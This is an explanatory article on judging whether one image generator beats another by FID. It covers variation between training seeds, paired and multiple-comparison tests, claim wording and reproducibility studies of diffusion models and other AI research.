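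A baseline without released weights can't be rescored, but the new model can be scored under the baseline's published settings as well as its own. The representation-autoencoder researchers did this by also reporting their model with random labels. This approach works only if the baseline's paper states its settings, as *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* does in a few lines. That paper gives the scoring library, the 1,281,167 real images, the 50 generated images per class, the solver and the range of guidance strengths, and it lists the results that used a different solver.

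## Deciding whether one model is better

Suppose two models' FIDs differ by 2% after the same length of training, with the same kind of schedule, equal tuning and identical scoring. Retraining either model with new seeds would typically change its FID by about 1%, so the gap may be due to chance. With a short calculation, a reader can use the scores in a published table to find how often two equally good models would differ by this much.

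### Two models, one run each

Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's FID over retrained copies. Each of the two scores has its own luck, and the variances of independent quantities add:

variance of the gap = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

If the FID of each model has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the gap between single runs of two models has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. If the models are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the gap will exceed 1.96 × 1.41σ = 2.77σ only 5% of the time, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Dufour and colleagues measured a median coefficient of variation of 1.3% for SiT, so two single runs have to differ by at least 3.6% of the FID to reach that cut-off.

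Here is the calculation for scores of 34.7 and 34.0, with the σ of 0.44 measured for SiT-B/2:

1. The gap is 0.7.
2. The standard deviation of the gap is 1.41 × 0.44 = 0.62.
3. The gap is 0.7 ÷ 0.62 = 1.13 standard deviations.
4. A normal distribution falls at least that far from its centre, in either direction, 26% of the time.

So two training runs of the same model would differ by 0.7 or more about one time in four. Sampling noise raises this to 28% if each score comes from a single set of 50,000 images. Dividing the gap by σ alone gives 11%, which makes the result look much stronger than it is because it ignores the random variation in the second model's score.

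The 26% isn't the probability that the models are equal, which also depends on how plausible the improvement was beforehand. A gap below 3.6% doesn't show that they are equal either. If one model really is 2% better, comparing one run of each ranks them correctly 86% of the time, but the gap exceeds 3.6% in the right direction only 19% of the time. Any gap that does is at least 1.8 times the true difference, so the significant gaps reported in single-run papers tend to be exaggerated.

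Assuming a normal distribution is reasonable for SiT. Dufour and colleagues found that the best and worst seeds at every checkpoint were 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.5 to 3.9 for normal samples of the same size. The assumption is bad for models whose training sometimes fails outright, such as the least-squares GAN that scored 87.1 ± 47.5 on CIFAR-10. For such models, the failure rate is worth reporting separately.

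### Several runs of each model

With n runs of each model, the standard deviation of the gap between the two averages falls to σ × √(2/n). If the team estimates σ from the same few runs, that estimate is uncertain, so the team replaces the 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. For five runs of each model the multiplier is 2.31, so the smallest significant gap is 2.31 × √(2/5) × 1.3% = 1.9%.

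| Runs of each model | Smallest significant gap if σ is already known | Smallest significant gap if σ comes from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | – |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Both columns assume a spread of 1.3%. Two runs of each model, judged only by their own spread, need a larger gap than one run of each judged by a σ that someone else measured. Someone else's σ is therefore very useful if it comes from a similar model. Five runs of each model also detect real improvements more often than single runs do. If the true difference is 2%, they detect it a little over half the time, compared with 19% for single runs.

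Welch's version of the test allows the two models to have different amounts of variation and different numbers of runs. It divides the gap between their mean scores by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is each model's standard deviation and n is its number of runs, and adjusts the degrees of freedom of the t distribution to match.

Confirming a very small gap between models takes many training runs. Dufour and colleagues estimate that narrowing the 95% interval for one model's average FID to less than ±0.1 takes at least 25 seeds when the FID is 15. Their own formula, 1.96 × 1.3% × 15 ÷ √n, gives 15 seeds. The estimate of 25 fits models at the noisy end of their range, with a spread of about 1.7%. Comparing two models takes more runs: an observed gap of 0.1 becomes significant at about 30 runs of each, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 requires about 60 of each.

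### Three thresholds from the same study

Dufour and colleagues give three thresholds below which a gap between models is inconclusive: about 1.3% in the abstract, about 2% in the advice to practitioners, and 3% to 4% in the section on model size. The next table shows how often two equally good models, trained once each, would differ by more than each threshold.

| Gap | Chance of a larger gap between equal models | Question it can answer |
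|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% | How far does one run typically land from its recipe's average? |
| 2% | 28% | Is the gap large enough to be worth repeating the runs? |
| 3% | 10% | Is there reasonable evidence of a difference? |
| 3.6% | 5% | Is the gap significant at the usual level? |
| 4% | 3% | Is it significant with a little to spare? |

A gap below 1.3% is inconclusive, and a larger gap is only weak evidence, because equally good models differ by more than 1.3% about half the time. The 2% figure is close to the standard deviation of the gap between equally good models, which is 1.8%. It works as a quick first check, which is how Dufour and colleagues recommend using it. Only a threshold of 3% to 4% comes close to a conventional significance test for single runs.

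The range of 3% to 4% is described as about twice the coefficient of variation. That matches the noisier SiT models, whose coefficients of variation are 1.5% to 2%. Twice the median coefficient would be 2.6%, which is roughly the right threshold for a different comparison, where a team trains its new model once and already knows the baseline's average from many runs.

The same group's project page has a calculator that takes an FID and a number of training seeds and returns a 95% error bar. For a single model with an FID of 15 and one seed, the bar is ±0.38. The error bar on the difference between two such models is 1.41 times as large, or ±0.54. Checking whether the two models' error bars overlap is too strict a test, because they overlap until the difference reaches 0.76.

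### A 3% gap and two possible verdicts

The conclusion drawn from the comparison in *Learning When to Denoise* depends heavily on the assumed σ. The guided scores are 1.023 for the new model and 1.056 for SFD-XL, a difference of 3.2%, and each is an average over three sets of images from a single training run.

Dufour and colleagues' results give two plausible values for the spread between training runs: 0.67% for guided scores and 1.3% for unguided ones. The calculation must also include the sampling noise that remains after averaging three sets.

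| Assumed variation between training runs | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap of 0.033 or more between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 0.013 | 1% |
| 1.3% | 0.021 | 12% |

The gap is significant under the first assumption but not under the second. The conclusion changes at a spread of about 1.0%, and neither model's spread is known well enough to tell whether it is above or below that. The 0.67% figure has the advantage of coming from guided scores, but it comes from one model size and from guidance tuned separately for every copy, while *Learning When to Denoise* used fixed strengths. In Dufour and colleagues' short learning-rate runs, guided scores varied by about 2% at the best rates, even with tuning.

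The guidance settings weaken the case further. The repeated scoring used a guidance strength of 1.4 for the new model and the released settings for SFD-XL. In the main table, both models used 1.5 and scored 1.047 and 1.06, a 1.2% gap that is inconclusive under either assumption.

The unguided scores, 2.404 and 2.614, differ by 8.4%. When σ is unknown, dividing the gap between two single runs by 2.77 gives the training variation that would make the gap insignificant. Here that is 3.0%, and none of the 76 combinations of SiT size and checkpoint had a spread above 2.1%. The new method also had the better unguided score when models were trained with two other sources of image features, by 31% and 7%. The unguided improvement is therefore very likely real, but the guided one is unresolved.

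This arithmetic doesn't account for differences in scoring. SFD-XL's published unguided FID was 2.54, but the same released model scored 2.614 when the researchers evaluated it themselves. That difference is about five times the standard deviation of the model's FID across sampling seeds. Comparing the new model with the published number would have given a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.21.

### Repeating the last stage of training

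Zhao and colleagues repeated training for their noise-selection method, but only the last 80,000 steps. Over three runs each, the average FID was 61.67 with ordinary noise and 59.96 with selected noise, a gap of 2.8%.

These six runs share their first 400,000 steps, so random variation from those steps cancels when their averages are compared. The remaining standard deviation is 0.02 to 0.03, far smaller than the gap of 1.71 between the averages. A 2.8% difference would be inconclusive under the rule for single runs, but that rule is for models trained separately from the beginning.

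They also tested two sources of randomness in their method separately, using a version of the rater that needs less compute. Retraining the rater with new seeds gave an average of 60.24, and keeping one rater while changing the continuation seed gave 60.25. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one rater that happened to train well.

The six runs can't show whether the gain would be as large from another starting point. When Zhao and colleagues started from step 100,000 or 500,000 of training, with one run of each kind, the final gains were only 0.35 and 0.22. They suggest that these gains are weaker because the settings were tuned for step 400,000, which is plausible but untested. A rater from the small model made almost no difference on the larger DiT-L/2, where the scores after 80,000 steps were 36.95 without it and 36.94 with it. A claim about the method in general would require repeating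 complete runs, each with its own early training.

### Paired comparisons

Starting two versions from the same checkpoint is a strong form of pairing. In a paired design, each run of model A has a partner run of model B that shares some source of luck, and the team analyses the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between partners, the standard deviation of one difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

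With ρ = 0 this is the familiar 1.41σ. With ρ = 0.5 it falls to σ, which is worth as much as doubling the number of runs. Here is an invented example with five pairs:

| Invented FID scores | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12.10 | 12.35 | 11.95 | 12.50 | 12.20 | 12.22 |
| Model B | 11.98 | 12.18 | 11.90 | 12.33 | 12.06 | 12.09 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

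An ordinary t test ignores the pairs and compares the gap of 0.13 with the spread of the scores in each row. It gives p = 0.32, which doesn't show that either model is better. The paired test uses only the differences in the bottom row. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so their average has a standard error of 0.05 ÷ √5 = 0.022. The gap is 5.9 times that, which gives p of about 0.004 with four degrees of freedom.

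Pairing runs of two models helps only if chance affects both runs similarly, and giving them the same seed may not ensure that. Dufour and colleagues tested whether a combination of image order and training noise that worked well for one set of initial weights also worked well for others. Across ten sets of weights and 15 combinations, the agreement (Kendall's W) was 0.11 to 0.13, no better than random. If the same data order and noise don't affect two copies of one architecture similarly, they are unlikely to do so for two different architectures.

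Sharing the initial weights looks more promising. Rankings of the ten sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.36 from one pairing to another. If the same correlation held between a model and a modified version with the same architecture, sharing weights would cut the spread of the gap between their scores by about a fifth. This takes no extra compute, but it isn't possible for models with different architectures. If pairing doesn't help, the paired test is slightly worse than the unpaired one because it has fewer degrees of freedom. The team should choose the test before seeing the scores.

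### The probability that one model beats another

With enough runs, any true difference becomes statistically significant, however small. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a criterion that also considers the size of the difference. A team uses the share of paired runs in which the new algorithm does better to estimate the probability that it would outperform the other in a single run. The team claims an improvement only if that probability is high enough.

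For normally distributed scores with a spread of 1.3%, the probability follows from the true difference between the models' averages:

| True difference | Chance that the better model wins a single-run comparison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 2% | 86% |
| 3.6% | 97% |

A team with 100 runs of each model could easily show that a 0.5% difference is statistically significant, but someone who trained each model once would see the worse one score better almost 40% of the time.

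In the invented example, model B wins all five pairs. But if we compare every run of B with every run of model A, B wins only 18 of the 25 comparisons, or 72%. The second figure is the relevant one for a reader who will train one of these models with new seeds and has no paired run to compare it with. Estimates from so few runs are also very uncertain. For example, eight wins in ten independent pairs are compatible with a true win probability anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

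Bouthillier and colleagues studied image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and a problem in immunology, but no generative models. The variation they measured was about as large as the improvements between successive published records on public leaderboards over several years. Many of those records were therefore probably not significant improvements.

### Rankings that change on retraining

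In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) measured how often a ranking of models stays the same after retraining. They trained ten well-known image classifiers on six data sets, with ten seeds for each combination. The seed changed the initial weights and the data order. To imitate a paper that trains every model once, they drew one run of each model at random and ranked the ten models by accuracy. They repeated this 1,000 times for each data set.

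The models' ranking varied greatly from draw to draw, especially on easy data sets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, nearly any conclusion from one draw would have failed in the next. The ranking was much more stable on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Only retraining could have shown which data sets gave stable rankings.

In one version of the experiment, every model used the settings published for residual networks (ResNets). In the other, each model was tuned separately with the same budget. Rankings were about as unstable in both, so equal tuning didn't solve the problem. PreActResNet, an improved ResNet, did not clearly rank first even with the settings meant to favour its family.

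Some conclusions did hold. The larger of two VGG networks beat the smaller one on every data set, while larger ResNets didn't beat smaller ones. These models were classifiers scored by accuracy, a simpler measure than FID, so the metric doesn't explain the instability. How often image generators would change rank depends on how close their scores are, and leading ImageNet models with guided FIDs between 1.0 and 1.3 often have very close scores.

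### Tables with many comparisons

When two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a team tries a method on 20 data sets and reports only the one where it won, the win may be due to chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten comparisons between single runs, each p value must be below 0.5%, and the smallest significant gap rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often more lenient. It sorts the p values and compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 10, the next with 5% ÷ 9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. For three tests with p values of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first result passes and the second fails, so the third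 is not significant either, even though 0.04 is below its limit.

A team needs to correct for multiple testing if it picks out its wins from a longer list of comparisons. A team that claims its model beats every baseline in the table doesn't need to, because every comparison must then be significant, and adding baselines only makes that harder.

Ablation tables, which show what each part of a method contributes, often consist of many small gains. Suppose a paper adds five components one at a time and each lowers FID by 1%. No single gain comes near 3.6%, but the first and last rows differ by about 5%, and fewer than 1% of comparisons between equally good models would show a gap that large. The full method probably beats the baseline, but the table can't show which components are responsible.

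The improvement at every step is some evidence of a real effect. If no component did anything, the scores of six independent runs would improve in order only once in 720 tries. This holds only if the table includes every component the team tried. If the team dropped the ones that made the score worse, the rows were bound to improve, and part of the total gain comes from picking the best of several runs.

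A better design uses each run to test every component. With three components, a team can train all eight combinations of on and off, then compare the average of the four runs that have a component with the average of the four that don't. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, half that of a comparison between two single runs. Adding the components one at a time would take 16 runs to reach the same precision. The eight-run design works best when each component's effect doesn't depend on the others.

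*Learning When to Denoise* describes its schedule with a polynomial and compares three degrees in a small ablation. After 70,000 steps, the FIDs for degrees 4, 5 and 6 were 6.89, 7.33 and 7.66. After 120,000 steps, they were 4.93, 4.80 and 5.13. The best degree changed from 4 to 5, but the final gap between those two was only 2.7%. The researchers kept degree 4 because it was the simplest that worked. They sensibly claimed only that all three degrees beat the older schedule, which scored 6.22 after 120,000 steps. The smallest gap to the older schedule was 19%.

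### When repeated runs cost too much

The usual objection is that requiring five full runs of every model would be too expensive for most university groups and would probably slow the search for new ideas. This is true for the largest models, but there are several cheaper options.

If one group trains a baseline ten times and publishes the scores, another group can train its new model once under the same conditions. The standard deviation of the gap is then σ × √(1 + 1/10), and the smallest significant gap falls from 3.6% to 2.7%, or to 3.1% if σ is estimated from those ten runs. Van der Wal and colleagues did something similar for language models by releasing about 7,000 checkpoints from their repeated runs, so others can study the variation without training anything.

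Another option is to repeat the short runs and do the long one once. Five runs of 80 epochs total 400 epochs, less than a third of one 1,400-epoch run. The short runs show whether the method helps reliably at 80 epochs, and the long run shows whether the lead seems to last. The short runs can't rule out a late reversal, and a single long run can't rule one out with much confidence.

Repeating runs with different seeds also takes less computation than the tuning that precedes it. In their 2019 study, Bouthillier and colleagues used computation equal to training more than 7,000 models for 120 epochs, about a sixth of it for repeated seeds and the rest for finding good settings. A team that has tried 50 combinations of settings can usually repeat the best one five times. Or it could try only 45 and use the computation saved for the five repeats.

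Ideally, every repeat would include its own search for good settings, because the result of the search also depends partly on chance. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues compared this ideal with searching once and then randomizing everything else in the repeats, such as initial weights, data order and the split between training and test data. Randomizing more of these sources brought the single-search estimate closer to the ideal one, with 51 times less compute.

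That sounds odd, because adding randomness ought to make a result noisier. Each single run does vary more, but the average improves. If runs share some of their luck, with correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

σ² × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

The first part shrinks as k grows, while the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to only about 3.6 independent ones. Randomizing more sources of variation lowers ρ, so a team comparing image generators shouldn't fix the initial weights or the data order across its repeats unless it is running a paired test.

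### Measuring the variation on a small model

A team that can't retrain its large model may be able to retrain a small one and use its σ instead. It should use σ as a percentage rather than a raw number, and even the percentage is only a rough guide. After 2 million steps, σ was 0.74% for Dufour and colleagues' smallest SiT model and 1.42% for their largest. A team that measured only the small model would set its threshold at 2.1%, but the large one needs 3.9%.

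The medium sizes gave safer estimates, at 1.24% and 1.72%. A model one or two sizes smaller than the large one, trained for the same number of epochs and scored with the same guidance, should avoid the worst errors. With only five runs, the estimate of σ could still be wrong by a third or more, so 2%, the top of the SiT range, is a sensible, cautious assumption. It puts the threshold for single runs at 5.5%.

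Repeating training runs only for smaller models can also miss failures. Both of van der Wal and colleagues' faulty runs were of the largest size.

### What one run justifies writing

Bouthillier and colleagues (2019) distinguish a model, meaning an architecture with its training procedure, from one trained instance of it. A single run measures the instance, for example by showing that a particular network has an FID of 7.3, which is all that matters to someone who plans to download the weights. A claim that a method improves FID covers every network the method could produce, so one run of each model supports it only if the gap in FID is large.

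They also separate exploratory research, which looks for new ideas, from empirical research, which tests a hypothesis. Both are useful. Their example is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015 with fairly little evidence for their explanation of why it worked. The method proved very useful, but later experiments contradicted the explanation. A single-run paper can therefore be a good contribution if its claims don't go beyond its evidence.

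For single runs of two image models, with an assumed spread of 1.3%, suitable wording depends on the gap:

| Gap | Wording that one run of each model supports |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | "The scores are too close to separate with one run of each." |
| 2% to 3.6% | "Our model scored lower in one run of each; the gap is within the range that retraining could produce." |
| 3.6% to about 6% | "Our model scored lower by more than seeds alone would usually explain, if its training varies as much as SiT's." |
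| Well above 6% | "Our method improves FID under these conditions." |

The words "matches" and "performs on par with" also need care, because two models with similar scores from single runs may really differ by several per cent in either direction. If the scores are 7.4 and 7.3, and retraining moves each by 1.3%, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 5% in favour of the new model to about 2% in favour of the old one. To claim that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one, a team should decide in advance how much worse it could be and still count as equal, then run enough seeds to rule out a larger deficit.

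## Publishing the recipe and having others rerun it

To check a claim that one model beats another, someone has to retrain both models, or at least work out how the original team trained each one. If a paper describes its own model in detail but the baseline in only one line, nobody can check the baseline results, however careful the statistics are.

### A one-page record

This is a completed record for an invented comparison, with an entry for each step of the work. "Same" in the last column means that the two models share the setting.

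| Item | Model A (baseline) | Model B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, 1,281,167 training images at 256 × 256, random horizontal flips | same |
| Network | 130 million weights | 134 million weights |
| Training length | 400,000 steps at batch size 256 (80 epochs) | same |
| Learning rate | AdamW; 0.0001 for 360,000 steps, then cosine decay to 0.000001 over 40,000; no warm-up | 0.0002, then the same decay to 0.000002 |
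| Weight averaging | EMA of 0.9999, fixed in advance | same |
| Checkpoint scored | Step 400,000 | same |
| Tuning | 12 full-length runs with seed 0: the published setting and 11 random draws | 12 full-length runs with seed 0, all random draws from the same ranges |
| Training seeds | 1 to 5, which set the initial weights, image order and noise; no failed runs | same |
| Guidance | Best of 16 strengths from 1.0 to 1.75, chosen on 10,000 images | same search |
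| Scoring | 50,000 fresh images, 50 per class, 250 sampling steps, ADM's code and stored statistics | same |
| FID of each run | 7.42, 7.36, 7.51, 7.45, 7.40 | 7.21, 7.30, 7.17, 7.26, 7.19 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 7.43, 0.06 | 7.23, 0.05 |
| Verdict | | B is better by 0.20 (2.7%); 95% interval 0.12 to 0.28 |
| To rerun | One command per seed; 90 GPU-hours; a new seed should score within 0.17 of the mean | same command with B's settings; within 0.16 |
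| Files released | Configuration, log and final weights of all five runs | same |

A team that has kept its configuration files can fill in most of this in an hour. The tuning row is the hardest to reconstruct, because people rarely keep a count of the settings they rejected.

The rerun row follows a form that Dong, Zhang and Zheng gave to conference authors in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026). For each table or figure, authors wrote down the command, the expected output, the running time and how far a rerun might differ. Without a stated range, one person could call a rerun that scores 7.55 a success and another a failure.

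The tolerance for comparing one new run of model A with the mean of five is 2.78 × 0.056 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.17, where 2.78 is the t multiplier for five runs.

Releasing the score of every run lets readers redo the statistics. *What Does a Stream Model Buy You in Flow Matching?* (2026) comes with one result file per seed, and its plotting script reads those files instead of hard-coding the numbers. In the image experiments, each seed fixes the initial weights, the data order and the noise draws, so another team can pair the runs in the same way.

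### A full recipe with one seed

A paper can disclose nearly all of its recipe and still leave the ranking of methods uncertain. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image–Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SSR, an extension of REG in which the generator also learns a compressed map of image features. The paper gives the batch size, optimizer, learning rate, EMA, loss weights, sampler and scoring code. It also states that "Each result uses one training seed" and explains that more seeds would have taken too much computing.

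Lai and colleagues disclose enough for a reader to sort their claims. On SiT-B/2 after 400,000 steps, SSR has an unguided FID of 9.79 and REG 15.11. Chance can't plausibly explain a 35% gap. With guidance, SSR's FID is 1.51 after 80 epochs, against 1.59 for REGLUE, a rival method, and 1.42 against 1.46 after 160. The gap at 160 epochs is 2.7%, which is too small to separate single runs. The gap at 80 epochs is 5%, but REGLUE's score comes from its own paper and a slightly different guidance setting. Lai and colleagues point out both problems.

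Because the recipe is public, readers can also see a small tuning difference between REG and SSR. In the main table, REG uses its published weight of 0.5 for the loss term that aligns the generator with the recognition network, while SSR uses 1. When Lai and colleagues gave REG a weight of 1 in a separate experiment, its FID improved from 15.11 to 14.35. About a seventh of SSR's lead in the main table therefore comes from that setting.

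Limited computing power is a fair reason not to run extra seeds on the largest network, but a weaker one on the smallest. Lai and colleagues trained more than 20 versions of SSR on SiT-B/2 for 200,000 steps each to see which parts mattered. Running four extra seeds each for SSR and REG at that size would have added eight runs.

Lai and colleagues' reruns of older methods are useful in themselves. Their REG scores on three network sizes were 15.11, 6.54 and 4.86, compared with published values of 15.2, 6.6 and 5.0. REPA on SiT-XL/2 scored 10.44 after 200,000 steps, 6% better than the 11.1 that Wu and colleagues list. If Lai and colleagues had used the published REPA score, SSR's lead over REPA would have looked larger than it was in their own runs.

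### When paper, configuration and weights disagree

A disagreement raises two separate questions: what the team did to get the published score, and whether the method works as the paper describes it. For the first, the best evidence is whatever the training run itself produced. In rough order of trust:

1. the log and saved optimizer state of the run that the team scored
2. the configuration file saved with that run
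3. the default settings in the public code, which someone may have tidied or changed since
4. the text of the paper

If the FID of the released weights differs from the published FID by much more than sampling noise, the team may have released a different run, or the two evaluations may differ.

A model's weights show the network's shape but not the loss or tuning used to train it. In *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation*, Mathew, Kumara and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an image model from its description and got 293.9 million weights, while the model's paper gave 280.2 million. They traced the difference to one part of each block, which outputs two sets of numbers (a scale and a shift) where an older network output only one. The published figure was the older network's size. A mismatch in weight count is a quick sign that two networks differ, although here the published number was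 probably wrong.

The text can also be wrong in a way that makes an experiment impossible. In 2019, Song and Ermon introduced a score-based model, a forerunner of today's diffusion models. Its network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more like real data. Generation repeats the update

new x = x + (α/2) · score + √α · random noise

while the noise level σ falls in stages from a large value to a small one. At each stage the step size α is ε × σ² ÷ (smallest σ)².

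Matosevic, Hein and Nuzzo (2020), in *[Re] Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, tried to repeat a small demonstration with two clusters of points. With the original paper's settings, noise levels from 10 down to 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the program crashed because its numbers became too large to store. A short calculation shows why. At the first level, α is 0.1 × (10 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,000. Far from the clusters the score is about −x ÷ (1 + σ²), or −x/101, so each update multiplies x by 1 − 500/101, which is roughly −4. Each of the 100 updates at this level therefore moves the point to the opposite side, about four times further out.

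The original code also crashed with those values. But the noise levels it actually used ran from 20 down to about 1.1. With these, each update multiplies x by about 0.96, so the points settle, and Matosevic and colleagues got a plot very similar to the published one. The 1.1 looks like a slip, because the code takes the logarithm of the largest noise level but not of the smallest, and so ends at e^0.1 instead of 0.1. A replication report should state both what Song and Ermon ran, as recorded in the code, and that the method described in the text doesn't work at these settings.

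### Three attempts to rebuild an image generator

For their main experiment, Matosevic and colleagues rebuilt Song and Ermon's model in different software and trained it on CIFAR-10. They got an FID (lower is better) of 33.0, against 25.32 in the original paper, and an Inception Score (higher is better) of 6.5, against 8.87.

The paper left out several details of the network, including the number of blocks at each level, where the network shrinks the image, and the starting values of some weights. Its description of the spacing between the pixels each filter reads didn't match the code. Matosevic and colleagues filled the gaps with common practice and looked at the code only when they had to.

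The original paper isn't to blame for all of the 30% gap. The reproducers knew that the original code used two blocks per level, but they used one to save compute after the original authors told them the number shouldn't matter much. They also picked the best checkpoint by FID on only 1,000 images, as the original did, but saved checkpoints half as often. FID varied a lot between checkpoints, so they suspected that this noisy selection had hurt their score. That is possible, but the smaller network seems at least as likely a cause, and they didn't test either explanation.

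In the second attempt, four students at Carleton College (Qin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2020, *Text-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Networks*) rebuilt a GAN that edits photographs of birds to match a written description. The original team had trained for 600 epochs, but the students' longest run reached about 150 because their free computing service kept disconnecting and their losses kept turning into invalid numbers. Their images looked much worse than the originals, but they judged them by eye and didn't compute a score, so the size of the gap is unknown.

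Some of the trouble came from the paper, whose supplement put a softmax on the discriminator's single output. A softmax rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1, so a single number always becomes 1, and the discriminator would have called every image real. The code used a sigmoid, which gives a usable probability. The students also added up raw outputs where the code used a cross-entropy loss. Other problems were their own, including a wrongly coded loss and a habit of leaving tests until the end. When they finally tried the original code, it stopped with errors they couldn't fix without changing the network.

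Mathew and colleagues had more computing and a better-documented target. They rebuilt sCM, a method for making a diffusion model generate an image in one or two steps instead of dozens. One version, sCD, trains a student network to imitate a finished diffusion model, the teacher. The other, sCT, starts from the teacher's weights but learns from real images. No one had released suitable teachers, so Mathew and colleagues trained those as well. These are the FIDs:

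| Model | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, rebuilt | ImageNet at 64 × 64, published | ImageNet at 64 × 64, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.15 | 2.08 | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| sCD, one step | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.97 | 3.59 |
| sCD, two steps | 2.52 | 2.39 | 2.07 | 2.66 |
| sCT, one step | 2.85 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 4.34 |
| sCT, two steps | 2.06 | 2.09 | 2.93 | 3.98 |

On CIFAR-10, where the paper fully specifies the method, the rebuilt models match the published ones, so the training and scoring code is probably right. On ImageNet, the rebuilt students are 21% to 36% worse, which is enough to change a ranking. The published one-step sCD beats iCT-deep, an older method that scores 3.25, but the rebuilt one does worse than iCT-deep.

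Mathew and colleagues list several possible causes without settling on one. The original paper doesn't describe the small network that weights the loss, Mathew and colleagues used different attention code, and their teacher was already 8% worse than the original. They also had to use a longer weight average than the original paper prescribes (0.115 instead of 0.075 in Karras and colleagues' units). This helped, but their teacher was still worse than the original.

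None of the three teams traced its gap to an unreported epoch count or decay schedule. All three original papers stated how long to train, and Mathew and colleagues followed the prescribed schedule to the end. Most of the missing details concerned the network and the loss. Three cases are too few to show that schedules rarely cause such gaps, and a team that guessed a wrong schedule might never find out, because it would have to train again with another schedule to check.

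### How often a rebuild succeeds

Broader surveys cover AI research in general, not image generators. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI 2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues picked 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the others without contacting the authors.

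| Shared by the original team | Papers | Reproduced fully | Reproduced partly | Failed or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

This gives 86% for papers with code and data, 33% for those with only data, and 50% overall. The gap is large, but the sample is small. If sharing code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 6% of the time. Teams that share code may also be more careful in other ways.

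A paper could also count as a partial success when few of its results were reproduced. One such paper had 68 experiments. Gundersen and colleagues finished eight of them, and one agreed with the original.

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded what went wrong in each attempt. Five papers named a data set that didn't match the version online, and four didn't explain how they split the data for training and testing. The team couldn't reproduce any of these papers, but they reproduced all four that didn't specify their random seeds. Incomplete or poorly documented code also rarely prevented them from reproducing a paper. They conclude that the quality of code matters little as long as it is shared.

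That conclusion is probably too strong. Most code faults can be found only in papers that share code, and six of those seven papers were successfully reproduced, so nearly any such fault would look harmless. The finding about seeds also depends on counting a reproduction as successful if it reached the same conclusion as the original. An unstated seed matters little if the original gap was large, but it matters a great deal when two image models are 2% apart.

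An earlier and larger study used a stricter test. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at anyone else's code, and succeeded with 63.5%. He scored each paper on 26 features to see which ones went with success:

- Papers that specified their hyperparameters were easier to rebuild.
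- So were papers that emphasized experiments over proofs.
- Papers with no pseudocode did as well as papers with detailed, code-like pseudocode. Descriptions in high-level steps did worse.
- When authors answered his questions, he succeeded 85% of the time. When they didn't, he succeeded 4% of the time.

Gundersen and colleagues found no such link for hyperparameters. They reproduced four of the six papers that hadn't shared them. Six papers are too few to contradict Raff, who also had no code to check for missing values. Testing a guessed learning rate on an image generator that trains for a week takes much longer than it did for most of the papers in either study, so Raff's result seems the better guide for such a model.

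The gap between 85% and 4% may partly reflect which authors reply, since people whose work holds up have less reason to ignore questions. Raff acknowledges that he did all the work himself, on papers that interested him, and that one of them took him four and a half years. He suggests measuring how long a reproduction takes instead of classifying papers as reproducible or not.

### What conferences ask for

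NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its current checklist in 2021 and took some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and add a short justification. The checklist doesn't count towards the page limit, and NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave it out.

Three of the questions are directly relevant to rankings. They cover whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether it gives the training details (such as data splits, hyperparameters, how the authors chose them, and the type of optimizer), and whether it reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. The questions don't mention training length, learning-rate decay or the number of tuning runs, so authors can honestly answer yes without reporting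 any of these.

*Adaptive Discretization for Consistency Models* (2025) answers "No" to the question about error bars, with the justification that FID uses 50,000 images and so varies very little. This misses the point of the question because it covers only sampling noise, not the variation from retraining.

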